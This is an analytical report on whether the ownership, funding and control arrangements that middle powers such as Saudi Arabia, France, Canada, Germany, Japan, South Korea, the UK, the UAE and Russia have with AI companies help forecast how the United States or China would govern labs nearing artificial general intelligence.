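# Whether middle-power AI champion arrangements predict state–lab relations in leading AI powers

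## What is being predicted, and from which cases?

Governments have very different relationships with the companies that train large AI models. In May 2025, Saudi Arabia founded its own company, HUMAIN, which is owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, PIF (PIF, 2025). The crown prince chairs both the fund and the company, according to Saudi Gazette's *Crown Prince launches HUMAIN, new PIF-owned AI company to drive global innovation* (2025). The United States government has no such company. It deals with private firms, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that are well ahead of anything it could build itself. Anderson-Samways and Delaney report in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* that four of the eleven forecasters and policy experts they brought together put government laboratories "far behind the industry frontier" in computing power and especially in talent.

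France, Germany, Canada, the UAE, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the UK have also each made some arrangement with AI companies, and the nine countries' choices range from full state ownership to partnership with foreign firms. The question is whether those choices help predict how the United States or China would treat a company close to artificial general intelligence. This is hard to answer partly because no government has been through that situation from start to finish, so any forecast must rely on cases that differ from it in some important way.

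### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time, and a lab is an organisation, usually a company, that trains large general-purpose models. The United States and China are the leading powers. A middle power is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight whose labs are not at the frontier, so Russia and Canada both count. A national AI champion is an AI company that a government favours with money, computing power, contracts or political backing because it is domestic.

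An arrangement covers who owns a lab, who pays for it, and which decisions the state can make or block. A forecaster wants to know the end state, meaning the lasting arrangement between a state and its labs once AGI is near or has arrived. Today's arrangements may not last that long. HUMAIN's is already changing. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company, which has grown largely on state capital, is now seeking outside investment and hopes to list its shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029.

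### Ownership and control

Nationalization, strictly speaking, is the transfer of a private company or its assets into state ownership. Many people use the word more loosely for any heavy state involvement, which causes some of the disagreement about what Washington will do. A state can own a lab without controlling it, or the reverse.

The US Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, but a private-sector partner runs it day to day. A government can also have control without ownership. In the section "IV. The Project" of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the example of Boeing, a private company that can sell civilian jets freely but stealth fighter jets only to the government.

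A government can also have some kinds of control over a lab without having others. Anderson-Samways and Delaney needed a strict definition for their forecast, so they counted a project as government-led only if the government both decides when to start and stop developing a model and acquires the finished model to deploy as it sees fit. This would exclude a case where the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and could order a halt, but never does, and the company then deploys the model itself. It would also exclude a law requiring companies to give the government a copy of any model with militarily important abilities, if officials had no part in the training. In both cases the state would still hold a serious power over a lab in which it owned no shares. Another such power is release authority, the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model is made available.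 A government with release authority could leave a lab's ownership unchanged and still make the decision that matters most to its shareholders.

### Rival forecasts for Washington

In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development: "By 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project", which he called The Project. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, to follow soon after AGI and make the existing American arsenal obsolete. He argues that no government would leave such a system under the sole command of a company's chief executive. He also argues that a company could not by itself protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from a determined Chinese effort to steal them, and he thinks this problem alone requires a government project. He bases the timing on two episodes in which the US government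 moved late and then very fast. Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his work on the chain reaction, and the full-scale bomb effort began in December 1941, more than two years after Einstein's letter to the president. In early 2020 Congress went within weeks from near-indifference about Covid to appropriating more than a tenth of GDP.

Aschenbrenner imagines the Project as something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so it need not be nationalization in the strict sense. It could perhaps be a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government, which the labs join "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by May 2026 the labs had not merged and Congress had not approved the trillions Aschenbrenner predicted. Some of the deadlines, however, run to 2027 and 2028.

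Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, also writing in 2024, expected Washington to gain a great deal of control over the labs through many separate policy tools while leaving them privately owned. They call this soft nationalization. They give two reasons for expecting it. First, some frontier labs belong to corporations worth more than a trillion dollars, which have built their long-term plans around the models. Seizing the labs would start an enormous legal and political fight, and officials might well fear that it would slow the research that keeps the country ahead. Second, the government gains little from ownership if it can satisfy its security worries by adding one requirement after another. Cheng and Katzke treat full nationalization as a last resort, but they gave no probabilities. Their first reason is the weaker one because it assumes a fairly calm government. Officials who believed that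 the next model could decide a war might not be deterred by lawsuits.

The mildest forecast is that the labs stay private and face ordinary regulation. One reason to expect this is that the United States never had to take over the electricity, steel or computing industries to keep its weapons secret, even though every tank and missile depends on them. It could guard the last few steps of production and buy the rest on the open market. The same approach might work for AGI if it is a similarly general input, which users must combine with their own data and tools before it has any military use. But if a trained model is already a weapon when it leaves the data centre, this comparison fails, and Aschenbrenner's comparison with the atomic bomb looks better.

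Some of the participants Anderson-Samways and Delaney consulted had more practical reasons to doubt a government takeover. They thought that officials tend to favour the market and have little expertise of their own, and that the labs may reach AGI before a slow-moving government has set up a project. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a version of the private outcome in which AGI ventures are open to international investment and work within a government's rules. He thinks the status quo "already roughly approximates" this model, but he is evaluating it as a policy, not predicting that it will last.

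Available forecasts favour private ownership. In July 2026 forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance that the first AGI comes from a research group within a for-profit corporation at 87%, and from one within a government project at 11%. These figures are weaker evidence about control than they seem. A lab that needs an official's signature for every release would still count as part of a for-profit corporation, so the 87% is compatible with Cheng and Katzke's view.

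Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked a question closer to control. In a structured workshop, they asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy to assume that an AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold is first developed in the United States by 2035. Participants then estimated the chance that a government-led project, strictly defined, would build and acquire that system. The average answer was 34%, with the experts at 40% and the forecasters at 28%. The average 90% interval was very wide, from 11% to 61%. Participants gave the following chances to the different forms such a project might take.

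| Form of government-led project | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of several labs under government leadership | 14% |
| Contract with a single private lab | 9% |
| Government lab from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalization of a private lab partway through | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a private lab | 3% |

Two-thirds of the 34% went to consortia and voluntary contracts. Only about eight percentage points went to the two forms in which a single government lab finishes the work. The remaining 66% includes every future in which Washington supervises the labs closely or takes a copy of the model after a company has built it, so it is not a forecast of light regulation either.

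Talk of public ownership has increased since the 2024 forecasts. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs. A month later, OpenAI's Sam Altman was reportedly floating a plan for leading AI companies to give US sovereign funds five percent of their equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A five percent stake would give the government some ownership but very little control. A later section tests the forecasts against what Washington has done.

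All of this concerns the United States. Aschenbrenner says little about China beyond supposing that the Communist Party will have launched "a formidable AGI effort", and he does not say who would own the labs that carried it out.

### From nine countries to two

None of these forecasters argues from the middle powers. Aschenbrenner's main precedents are American, and he mentions the UK, Japan and South Korea only as partners in a US-led coalition. Anderson-Samways and Delaney gave their participants five reference classes, which are sets of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability. The classes covered 35 innovations in all and left out technologies developed outside the United States. The base rate, or how often an outcome occurred in a class, depended heavily on the class chosen. The government had led 23% of past AI developments and 78% of megaprojects. One participant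 pointed out that the data included no case of nationalization.

That gap is a fair reason to look abroad. Saudi Arabia, for example, has a working state-owned AI company, which the American record lacks. But nobody seems to have published the whole inference from middle powers to leading ones, which combines three claims that are easy to confuse. The range claim is that the middle-power cases show which end states are possible. The frequency claim is that arrangements common among middle powers are therefore more likely in leading powers. The mechanism claim is that the causes behind the middle-power cases would also operate in the United States or China.

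States without frontier labs have to buy, subsidize or partner to get advanced AI at all, so their arrangements may reflect only that lack. Those arrangements may therefore be a poor guide to the United States and China, which already have leading labs and must decide how far to control them. This objection applies to all the middle-power cases, though not equally.

A weak version of the range claim is almost certainly true, since a single state-owned AI company is enough to show that a state can own one. No number of cases could prove the strong version, that they cover everything that could happen. The objection is also a reason to expect certain gaps. A country with no frontier labs cannot merge several of them into a consortium, which is the form of government-led project that the workshop participants thought most likely. It also has not had to decide whether a frontier model built on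 its own soil may go on sale. The strong version would gain support if American and Chinese policies kept resembling things that Paris or Abu Dhabi had already tried. One clear arrangement in a leading power with no counterpart among the nine cases would disprove it.

The frequency claim is much harder to support. With nine cases, moving one country from one category to another changes both categories' shares by eleven percentage points, so the result depends a good deal on who classifies the countries. Counting also treats the cases as independent, which they are not if governments copied one another or signed up with the same foreign supplier. The claim would have good support if, with earlier technologies, leading states had usually chosen the arrangement most common among follower states. It would be weaker if middle powers whose labs are closer to the frontier relied less on subsidy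 and foreign partnership. The frequencies would then mostly reflect distance from the frontier, which is what sets the leading powers apart.

The number of cases matters much less for the mechanism claim. One well-documented case could support it if the case shows why the state acted and the same reason is present in a leading power. A government's decision to fund a lab because private investors will not has little bearing on American labs with abundant private capital. Other reasons might apply in leading powers too. A government that insists on a say over a model its army relies on is afraid of losing control of something vital, and a state with frontier labs at home has at least as much cause for that fear.

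To test the claim, one would look for officials in Washington or Beijing who state the same worry as a middle power and then take the same step. If they state the worry repeatedly but never take the step, that counts against the claim. A matching step alone is weak evidence because it can have a different cause. For example, a middle power might demand influence over a lab to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, while Washington might demand it because a model has learned to break into computer networks.

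## What arrangements have middle powers made with AI companies?

Calling a company a "national champion" leaves out most of what a forecaster needs to know: who owns the company, who pays for its work, what the state can decide or block, and why the state got involved. The state's powers are the hardest of these to establish, because governments announce the size of an investment but rarely publish the shareholder agreement. The only evidence of the state's motives is the reasons officials gave, which may not be all the reasons they had.

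The UAE has two rows in the table because Abu Dhabi runs its own developer and also buys shares in American ones.

| Case | Who owns it | Who pays | What the state can decide or block | Why the state came in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia: HUMAIN | PIF, the sovereign wealth fund | Mostly the state; the company now wants outside investors | Anything an owner can: board, budget, strategy, sale | To build an industry besides oil |
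| UAE: Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi's government | Abu Dhabi's government | Research, budget and the terms of each model's release | Prestige and home-grown research |
| UAE: MGX | Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 | Abu Dhabi, alongside private investors in each lab | Its own purchases; little inside the labs | Returns and access to American AI |
| France: Mistral | Founders and private investors, with small public holdings | Mostly private investors; some French and EU money; public contracts | Large foreign purchases of shares | Less dependence on American and Chinese suppliers |
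| Canada: Cohere | Private investors; Ottawa is buying a small stake | Mostly private investors; up to C$1.6 billion from Ottawa | Headquarters, jobs and spending in Canada; other rights undisclosed | Control over data and a share of the profits |
| Germany: Aleph Alpha, merging into Cohere | Private investors; Berlin plans a one-euro stake | Mainly the retailer Schwarz Group | Special rights, not yet public in detail | Digital sovereignty, jobs and research |
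| Japan: GENIAC | Each developer's private owners | The state pays part of the computing costs | Which projects get a subsidy | Domestic skill in building models |
| South Korea: model contest | Each developer's private owners | The state supplies chips and data; companies pay the rest | Who stays in the contest, and what counts as a Korean model | An independent national model |
| UK: agreements with foreign labs | Foreign companies; Google owns DeepMind | The companies | Some takeovers; access to models depends on consent | Access, investment and safety testing |
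| Russia: Yandex | Russian investors, led by the company's managers | Private buyers and the company's own revenue | The terms of the 2024 sale | To end foreign ownership |

### State-owned developers in the Gulf

Saudi Arabia has the simplest arrangement of the nine, because the state owns HUMAIN. The company builds data centres, sells cloud computing and develops Arabic language models, so its business is broader than that of a lab such as OpenAI. In October 2025 PIF and Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, signed a non-binding outline under which Aramco would take a significant minority stake and PIF would keep the majority. That would move part of HUMAIN from one state-controlled owner to another. HUMAIN now wants outside investment and a share listing, which would be a bigger change because the new owners might object to a government decision. PIF could still outvote them if it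 kept more than half the shares.

HUMAIN is Saudi-funded, and the Saudi government presents it as part of Vision 2030, the crown prince's programme for reducing the kingdom's reliance on oil. But its most important equipment is American, and it needs a US export licence to buy advanced Nvidia chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, and set the same ceiling for G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The US government can therefore influence how fast HUMAIN grows without owning a share of it.

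The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi is a government research centre, so it has no private shareholders. It belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council, which is in charge of the emirate's research policy. The institute trains the Falcon language models and publishes their weights.

Falcon's licences are a small example of a state body exercising release authority. In May 2023 the institute published Falcon 40B under terms that required larger commercial users to pay a royalty. Within days it made the model free for everyone. That September it released the larger Falcon 180B under terms that required companies to get permission before offering it as a hosted service. The institute could make each choice without asking an investor. However, none of these decisions concerned a dangerous model, and Falcon was not at the frontier.

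Besides its work on Falcon, the UAE became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI and its backers. G42 is building the first site in the UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and the American software company Oracle are to operate. Chatham House, a London think tank, uses the country as its example of "alignment", a strategy in which a middle power commits itself to one superpower's technology in return for access and investment. The think tank judges that Abu Dhabi bargained well, with capital and energy as its main assets, but that the country depends on American technology and has little ability to adapt if Washington's priorities change.

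### Mistral's public and private investors

Three French researchers who had worked at Google and Meta founded Mistral, which is still private, in Paris in 2023. On 8 September 2026 it announced that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of about €21 billion, bringing its total since 2023 to about €6 billion (Oman Observer, *French AI Mistral raises $3.5 bn amidst strategy shift*, 2026). Its American rivals have raised far more.

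Accounts of who led the round differ. Oman Observer reports that Samsung Electronics led it and that the Scaleup Europe Fund, which holds European Union money, contributed. ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* names the two as joint leaders. The difference is somewhat relevant because the lead investor usually negotiates the terms for the others. The only public money either account identifies is European, and neither mentions Bpifrance, France's public investment bank. A year earlier, Bpifrance was among the existing investors that joined Mistral's September 2025 round, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). Caisse des Dépôts is the French state financial institution that owns half of Bpifrance.

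These public investors can have bought only a small part of Mistral. The 2025 round raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, put in €1.3 billion for roughly 11% of the company. That left at most €400 million, or about 3.4% of the company, for Bpifrance and at least six other investors. Investors in the 2026 round bought about a seventh of Mistral in total, so the Scaleup Europe Fund would have been a minority shareholder even if it had supplied all the money. Bpifrance also held some shares from before 2025, but nothing suggests that it held enough to change this conclusion.

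The French state also pays Mistral as a customer. At the end of 2025, the Ministry of the Armed Forces signed a framework agreement with the company that gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to its models. Such a contract can matter more to a young company than a small shareholding because it brings in revenue every year and reassures other buyers.

The reason most often given for backing Mistral is fear of dependence on American suppliers. President Trump added to that fear in June 2026 when he briefly restricted foreign use of an Anthropic model. Johan Bergqvist, Mistral's chief financial officer, told Reuters that politics can affect access to AI systems and that customers should protect their supply. He has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but many of his customers seem to agree. ITPro reports that Mistral had more than 125 large business customers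 in 20 countries by September.

### "State-backed" in Paris and Riyadh

"State-backed" is a fair description of both Mistral and HUMAIN, but the French and Saudi governments have very different powers over the companies' decisions.

In August 2026 Mistral outlined a change of strategy. It would keep developing models but would also build data centres, two of them in France and Sweden, and help customers run other companies' models, including Chinese ones. This was a large decision for French policy because the country's best-known lab was moving away from relying only on models that compete directly with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Officials could have argued for or against the change, and Bpifrance may have had a chance to comment as a shareholder, but neither had a deciding vote. If HUMAIN considered a similar change, such as renting out computing power instead of training models, the decision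 would go to a board chaired by the crown prince, and PIF could replace executives who resisted.

Both governments can stop a foreign takeover. PIF can refuse to sell, while France relies on its foreign investment law. Under that law, the economy minister must approve a purchase that takes a non-EU investor past 25% of the votes in a French company doing sensitive work, which includes AI research. France would have this power even if no public body had ever invested in Mistral. The threshold is high enough that Samsung could not have reached it through the 2026 round alone, which sold only about 14% of the company.

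Suppose each company had trained a model that officials thought too dangerous to release. The Saudi leadership could stop the release with an instruction. French ministers could ask Mistral to hold the model back and threaten to take their defence business elsewhere, but to compel the company they would need a law that applies to all developers. The most relevant is the EU's AI Act. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and since August 2026 it has been able to tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The closest thing to authority over Mistral's releases therefore belongs to a body outside the French government, and that authority does not come from French or EU investment in the company.

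HUMAIN also depends more on state money than Mistral does. It grew largely on state capital, so for now its survival would be at risk if PIF stopped funding it, while Mistral could carry on without Bpifrance's investment. Saudi Arabia can therefore direct HUMAIN, but France can only influence Mistral, reward it and block certain buyers from acquiring it.

### Canada, Germany and the Cohere merger

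In under two years, Canada has moved from subsidising an AI company to taking a stake in it. In December 2024 the government promised up to C$240 million towards computing power for Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI systems for businesses and governments. A year before the equity deal, the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, said, "We will build Cohere, and we will make it a Canadian champion" (quoted in Scott, 2026, *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve*). The government followed through on 29 October 2026, when Prime Minister Mark Carney committed it to an equity investment of up to C$1.6 billion. Scott thinks this is probably the largest equity investment the federal government has ever made in a single private technology company.

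The Canadian government's C$1.6 billion will buy only a small part of Cohere. Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, gives the company's valuation as $36 billion but does not specify the currency. The full C$1.6 billion is worth about 4.4% of the company if the valuation is in Canadian dollars, and nearer 3% if it is in US dollars. Private investors, including Nvidia, the telecommunications company Bell and Germany's Schwarz Group, are paying for most of the round, which Cohere says could reach $7 billion, as Potter (2026) reports in *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere*.

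Ottawa attached conditions. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere must

- create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030;
- commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in the country by the same year;
- stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada;
- invest in Canadian research partnerships and create openings for students and recent graduates;
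- keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

The government will pay in stages, and Cohere will report regularly on its progress. Presumably Ottawa could withhold a later instalment if Cohere fell short, which would give the government more leverage than a shareholding of this size usually brings. The published conditions mostly concern where Cohere spends and hires. None lets the government decide what the company trains or whether it may release a model. Ottawa may have rights it has not announced. Venture capital investors who talked to Scott still wanted to know what milestones Cohere has to meet and what control the government has acquired.

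Carney justified the deal by saying that sovereignty now depends on a country's ability to build, adopt and govern AI on its own terms. In particular, he wants Canadian businesses and public bodies to control where their sensitive data is stored and who can see it. He also wants Canadians to share in the profits. More such deals are likely, since the AI minister, Evan Solomon, has said this will not be a one-off. Canada also uses government purchasing. Solomon said "We take care of our champions", and heise online's *AI Collaboration* gives government contracts as an example.

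Germany's link to Cohere came through a merger. Aleph Alpha, a company from Heidelberg, develops small language models for businesses and government agencies. It had raised about $126 million in venture funding, a modest sum for the industry, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*. In April 2026 it announced a plan to combine with Cohere, and the two companies signed a merger agreement on 16 September.

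Cohere is in effect buying Aleph Alpha, though both companies call the deal a merger. A person familiar with the deal said this in April, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026). Cohere's shareholders were to get about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%, according to a Handelsblatt report cited by Mukherjee and Pasquini. The company will keep the name Cohere, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg. Samuel Weinbach, an Aleph Alpha founder, will lead its research.

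Most of the German money is private. Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland and was already a shareholder in Aleph Alpha, promised €500 million. *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), published by the group's digital arm, Schwarz Digits, describes the sum as structured financing. The deal would probably not have happened without Schwarz, in heise online's judgment.

The Canadian and German governments laid the groundwork for the companies' plan by announcing a digital alliance in December 2025 and a joint AI declaration in February 2026 (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). When the companies announced the plan, Fortune (2026) described it as part of a broader attempt by middle powers to develop alternatives to American and Chinese technology.

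In September Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty", along with investment in both home countries. On 26 November, Knauth (2026) reported in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* that the German federal government plans to buy a tiny stake in Cohere, with extensive special rights, for a symbolic one euro. The finance ministry has approved the purchase. A spokesman for the digital ministry said that the company undertakes to help make Germany more competitive in AI and to secure jobs, research and investment there. Knauth does not list the decisions that the special rights would let Berlin block, so it is unclear whether they cover a sale of the company or the handling of government data. Berlin is also considering a larger investment.

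The merger does not appear to have closed by late November. The September agreement still needed regulatory approval, and the companies expected to complete the merger before the end of the year. According to *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (McLauchlan, 2026), Cohere was "in the final steps" of the acquisition on 29 October. Knauth's report four weeks later describes the merger as agreed and does not mention its completion.

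If the deal goes through, Cohere will have commitments to two governments. The Canadian government wants jobs, computing infrastructure and a headquarters in Canada, and the German government wants jobs, research and investment in Germany. Cohere can satisfy both while it is growing. If it had to close a research centre, which country lost out would depend on which government had negotiated the stronger rights.

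### Subsidies in Japan and South Korea

Japan has spread its support over many developers. In February 2024 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry started the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC), which pays part of the cost of the computing power that companies and research groups need to train models. The first cycle supported 10 projects, including one by the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI. The second supported 20, and the third, which began in the summer of 2025, supported 24. The ministry decides which projects to support and for how long, but it takes no shares in return. If a developer loses its subsidy, it keeps its model and its ownership does not change.

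Chatham House classes Japan as a country that hedges. Japan buys chips from Nvidia, uses American cloud companies for computing power and access to frontier models, works with domestic companies such as SoftBank on telecommunications, and pays for Japanese-language models for government services. GENIAC fits that approach because its purpose is to keep enough skill in the country to build models and to change suppliers if necessary. Tokyo may be moving towards a more concentrated approach that would be much closer to picking a champion. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported a government plan to provide about ¥1 trillion over five years for a new company that would build a large domestic model, with SoftBank and the AI developer Preferred Networks among those involved.

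South Korea also started with several private developers, but it makes them compete to stay in its programme. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT selected five teams to build a "sovereign" foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can adapt). They were Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, which is owned by a games company. The government gave the teams access to scarce AI chips and data, and set them a target of at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. It planned to review them about every six months and drop teams until two remained.

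In its first review, in January 2026, the ministry removed two teams instead of the planned one, a harsher result than the companies expected. It removed NC AI because the team's results were too weak. It removed Naver Cloud, the AI arm of the country's largest internet company, because the image-processing component of its model used weights from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba. The ministry ruled that this did not meet its requirement for independence. It later added another start-up, Motif Technologies, to the remaining three teams.

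Naver's exclusion shows what the Korean state can and cannot do to AI companies. Officials could define what counted as a Korean model and withdraw support from a company far richer than any start-up in the contest, but they could not stop Naver from selling the model they had rejected. The threat of elimination is most serious for smaller teams, since a large company can survive on its own chips and customers. As in Japan, private investors still own the companies.

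### British agreements with foreign labs

DeepMind, a frontier AI developer based in London, has been foreign-owned since Google bought it in 2014 for more than $500 million. According to Chatham House, many people saw the sale at the time as a vote of confidence in British AI, but the institute now considers it "a major strategic loss". The government then had only narrow powers to intervene in takeovers. Parliament has since passed the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers review, block or undo acquisitions in sensitive industries, including AI. The government could now block a similar sale to a foreign company, but the Act does not give it a stake in DeepMind.

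The British government relies on agreements with foreign-owned companies for access to the most capable models. It signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. They cover matters such as the use of AI in public services, investment in Britain and cooperation on safety. The memoranda are voluntary, and the companies can withdraw from them. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, also depends on developers for access. It often gets access to a model before the public does, so Britain is better placed than most countries to know what a new system can do, but the institute has no legal power to prevent a release.

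Britain still mainly partners with foreign-owned labs, but in 2025 the government also set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that invests in British companies. At roughly C$1.85 to the pound, the unit's entire budget is a little under 60% of what Canada has committed to Cohere alone.

### Yandex's change of owners

The Russian government changed who owns the country's leading private AI company without buying it. Until 2024 Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and trains its own language models, belonged to a Dutch holding company listed on Nasdaq in New York. That structure became very hard to maintain after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Nasdaq stopped trading in the shares, and in June 2022 the EU imposed sanctions on the founder, Arkady Volozh, who then stepped down as chief executive. The Russian government required owners from countries it calls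 unfriendly to get official approval before selling Russian assets, and to sell at a discount of at least half.

In February 2024 the Dutch company agreed to sell its Russian businesses for 475 billion roubles, then about $5.2 billion. The buyers were a group of Russian investors led by Yandex's own managers, and included a fund connected to the oil company Lukoil. The sale closed in July, and the Dutch company kept a few businesses outside Russia and renamed itself Nebius. The state had to approve the buyers and had fixed the minimum discount, and the foreign shareholders had little choice but to accept or risk losing everything. Still, this was not nationalization in the strict sense, because no state body became the majority owner.

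The Russian state had influence over Yandex long before the sale. In 2009 the company issued a single "golden" share to Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, for one euro. The share let the bank block any single buyer from accumulating more than 25% of the company. In 2019 Yandex transferred the share to a new Public Interest Foundation, lowered the threshold to 10% and gave the foundation a say over transfers of important intellectual property and Russian users' data. The German government also plans to pay one euro for its stake in Cohere, though that stake may carry quite different rights.

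Russia also has a state-owned developer, Sber (formerly Sberbank), which trains the GigaChat models. The state holds just over half of its shares. Yandex is the more informative case because the government changed the ownership of a successful private company, whereas Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi built their developers from scratch.

### Gulf stakes in American labs

Some governments have also invested in frontier labs. Abu Dhabi's main vehicle is MGX, an investment company that the state fund Mubadala and G42 founded in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. MGX joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 and has invested in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2026 it was one of the leading investors in a $30 billion round for Anthropic. It was also an original investor in Stargate, alongside SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle.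 Saudi Arabia has invested through HUMAIN, which announced a $3 billion investment in xAI in February 2026.

These purchases make foreign states part-owners of American labs but give them little control. Such a minority investor cannot replace the chief executive or stop a model's release. It can hope for profit, good relations with the management and perhaps favourable treatment when the lab decides where to build its next data centre. American law also lets Washington limit what these investors get. A government committee that reviews foreign investment can examine even a small stake in a company with sensitive technology if the stake brings a board seat, access to unpublished technical information or a role in important decisions.

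Japan's largest investment in an American lab is private. SoftBank, a listed technology investor based in Tokyo, said in February 2026 that its commitments to OpenAI would reach $64.6 billion, for about 13% of the company. That is far more than the Japanese government has spent on GENIAC, but SoftBank answers to its shareholders, and its stake gives the government no vote at OpenAI.

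## Do these cases cover the range of possible end states?

Among the nine countries, Saudi Arabia owns its AI developer outright, Britain gets frontier models from companies it neither owns nor commands, and most of the others fall in between. Governments have so far kept these arrangements, so a forecaster could treat them as working models with known costs. Saudi Arabia controls HUMAIN directly but has had to pay for most of it, while Britain pays very little for access that lasts only as long as the companies agree. If Washington or Beijing wants a degree of control between these extremes, some middle power has probably tried it already.

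This argument assumes that the important differences are in how much the state owns, but two governments with the same shareholding can have very different powers. A forecaster who starts from the nine cases will also miss any option that all of them lack. A fairer test is to start from lists of options written with the leading powers in mind, and then look for middle-power counterparts.

### Cheng and Katzke's policy tools

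Cheng and Katzke's account of soft nationalization includes thirteen sets of tools that Washington could use, each running from mild to severe. They sort the tools into four groups:

- **Management:** officials could inspect labs, work inside them permanently, sit on their boards or sign contracts with them. At the extreme, the government could merge the labs' teams into a federal agency.
- **Operations:** the government could require a licence for large training runs, decide which customers a lab may serve, or limit its computing power.
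- **Security:** researchers might need clearances and permission to travel. The government could classify their findings or insist on a switch that lets an agency shut a model down.
- **Finance:** the government could buy a minority stake, a majority or the whole company. It could also take a golden share or cap investors' profits.

Cheng and Katzke expect governments to combine these tools. In one of their scenarios, American intelligence agencies learn in 2029 that China has made a breakthrough in autonomous weapons. The US government responds by funding a large military AI partnership with the labs, requiring clearances for key researchers, restricting what they can share abroad, placing representatives on the labs' boards and introducing permits for advanced chips. The labs remain privately owned throughout. Cheng later added that the US government probably wants only certain types of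 control over frontier AI.

The financial tools have the most middle-power counterparts. Canada is buying a minority stake in Cohere, Yandex issued a golden share, and PIF owns HUMAIN. Some of the management tools also have counterparts. The French armed forces have a contract with Mistral, and the Saudi crown prince chairs HUMAIN's board. The operations and security tools have much fewer. The EU bans some uses of AI, and Yandex's foundation has a say over transfers of important intellectual property, but none of the nine governments appears to license training runs, restrict AI researchers' travel or classify a private lab's findings. Of the five measures in the 2029 scenario, only the contracts and the board seats have clear middle-power examples.

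### A central project or an allied partnership

The US government could go further and bring AGI development into a single project under its direct control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it is likely or desirable. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model or to give an existing one wider access. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

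HUMAIN and the Technology Innovation Institute are evidence that a state can own and run an AI developer, but nothing public suggests that an independent board or the technical staff at either could stop work that the country's rulers wanted. Treating "full state ownership" as a single end state hides the difference between state-owned developers that have such an internal check and those that don't. That difference determines whether anyone can restrain the government once it is the developer.

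A government could also share the work with allies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a US-led public-private partnership modelled on the F-35 fighter jet programme. Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 with subcontractors, and allies such as Britain, Canada and the Netherlands share the cost. How much each ally contributes affects how much technology it receives and how soon it gets the aircraft.

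The AI partnership would start with a pilot. Its members would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train a frontier model with help from private labs and cloud companies. If the pilot succeeded, they would build a larger cluster for each new generation of models. Eventually they would absorb the remaining private and national projects, perhaps by giving the partnership first or exclusive access to the best chips. Licensed organisations in each member country could then offer the model to local users. Belfield expects that the US government would make the decisions and that allies could object or withdraw.

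Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. The partnership ranks first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgments, but the low feasibility ranking is a reason to look for existing arrangements like it.

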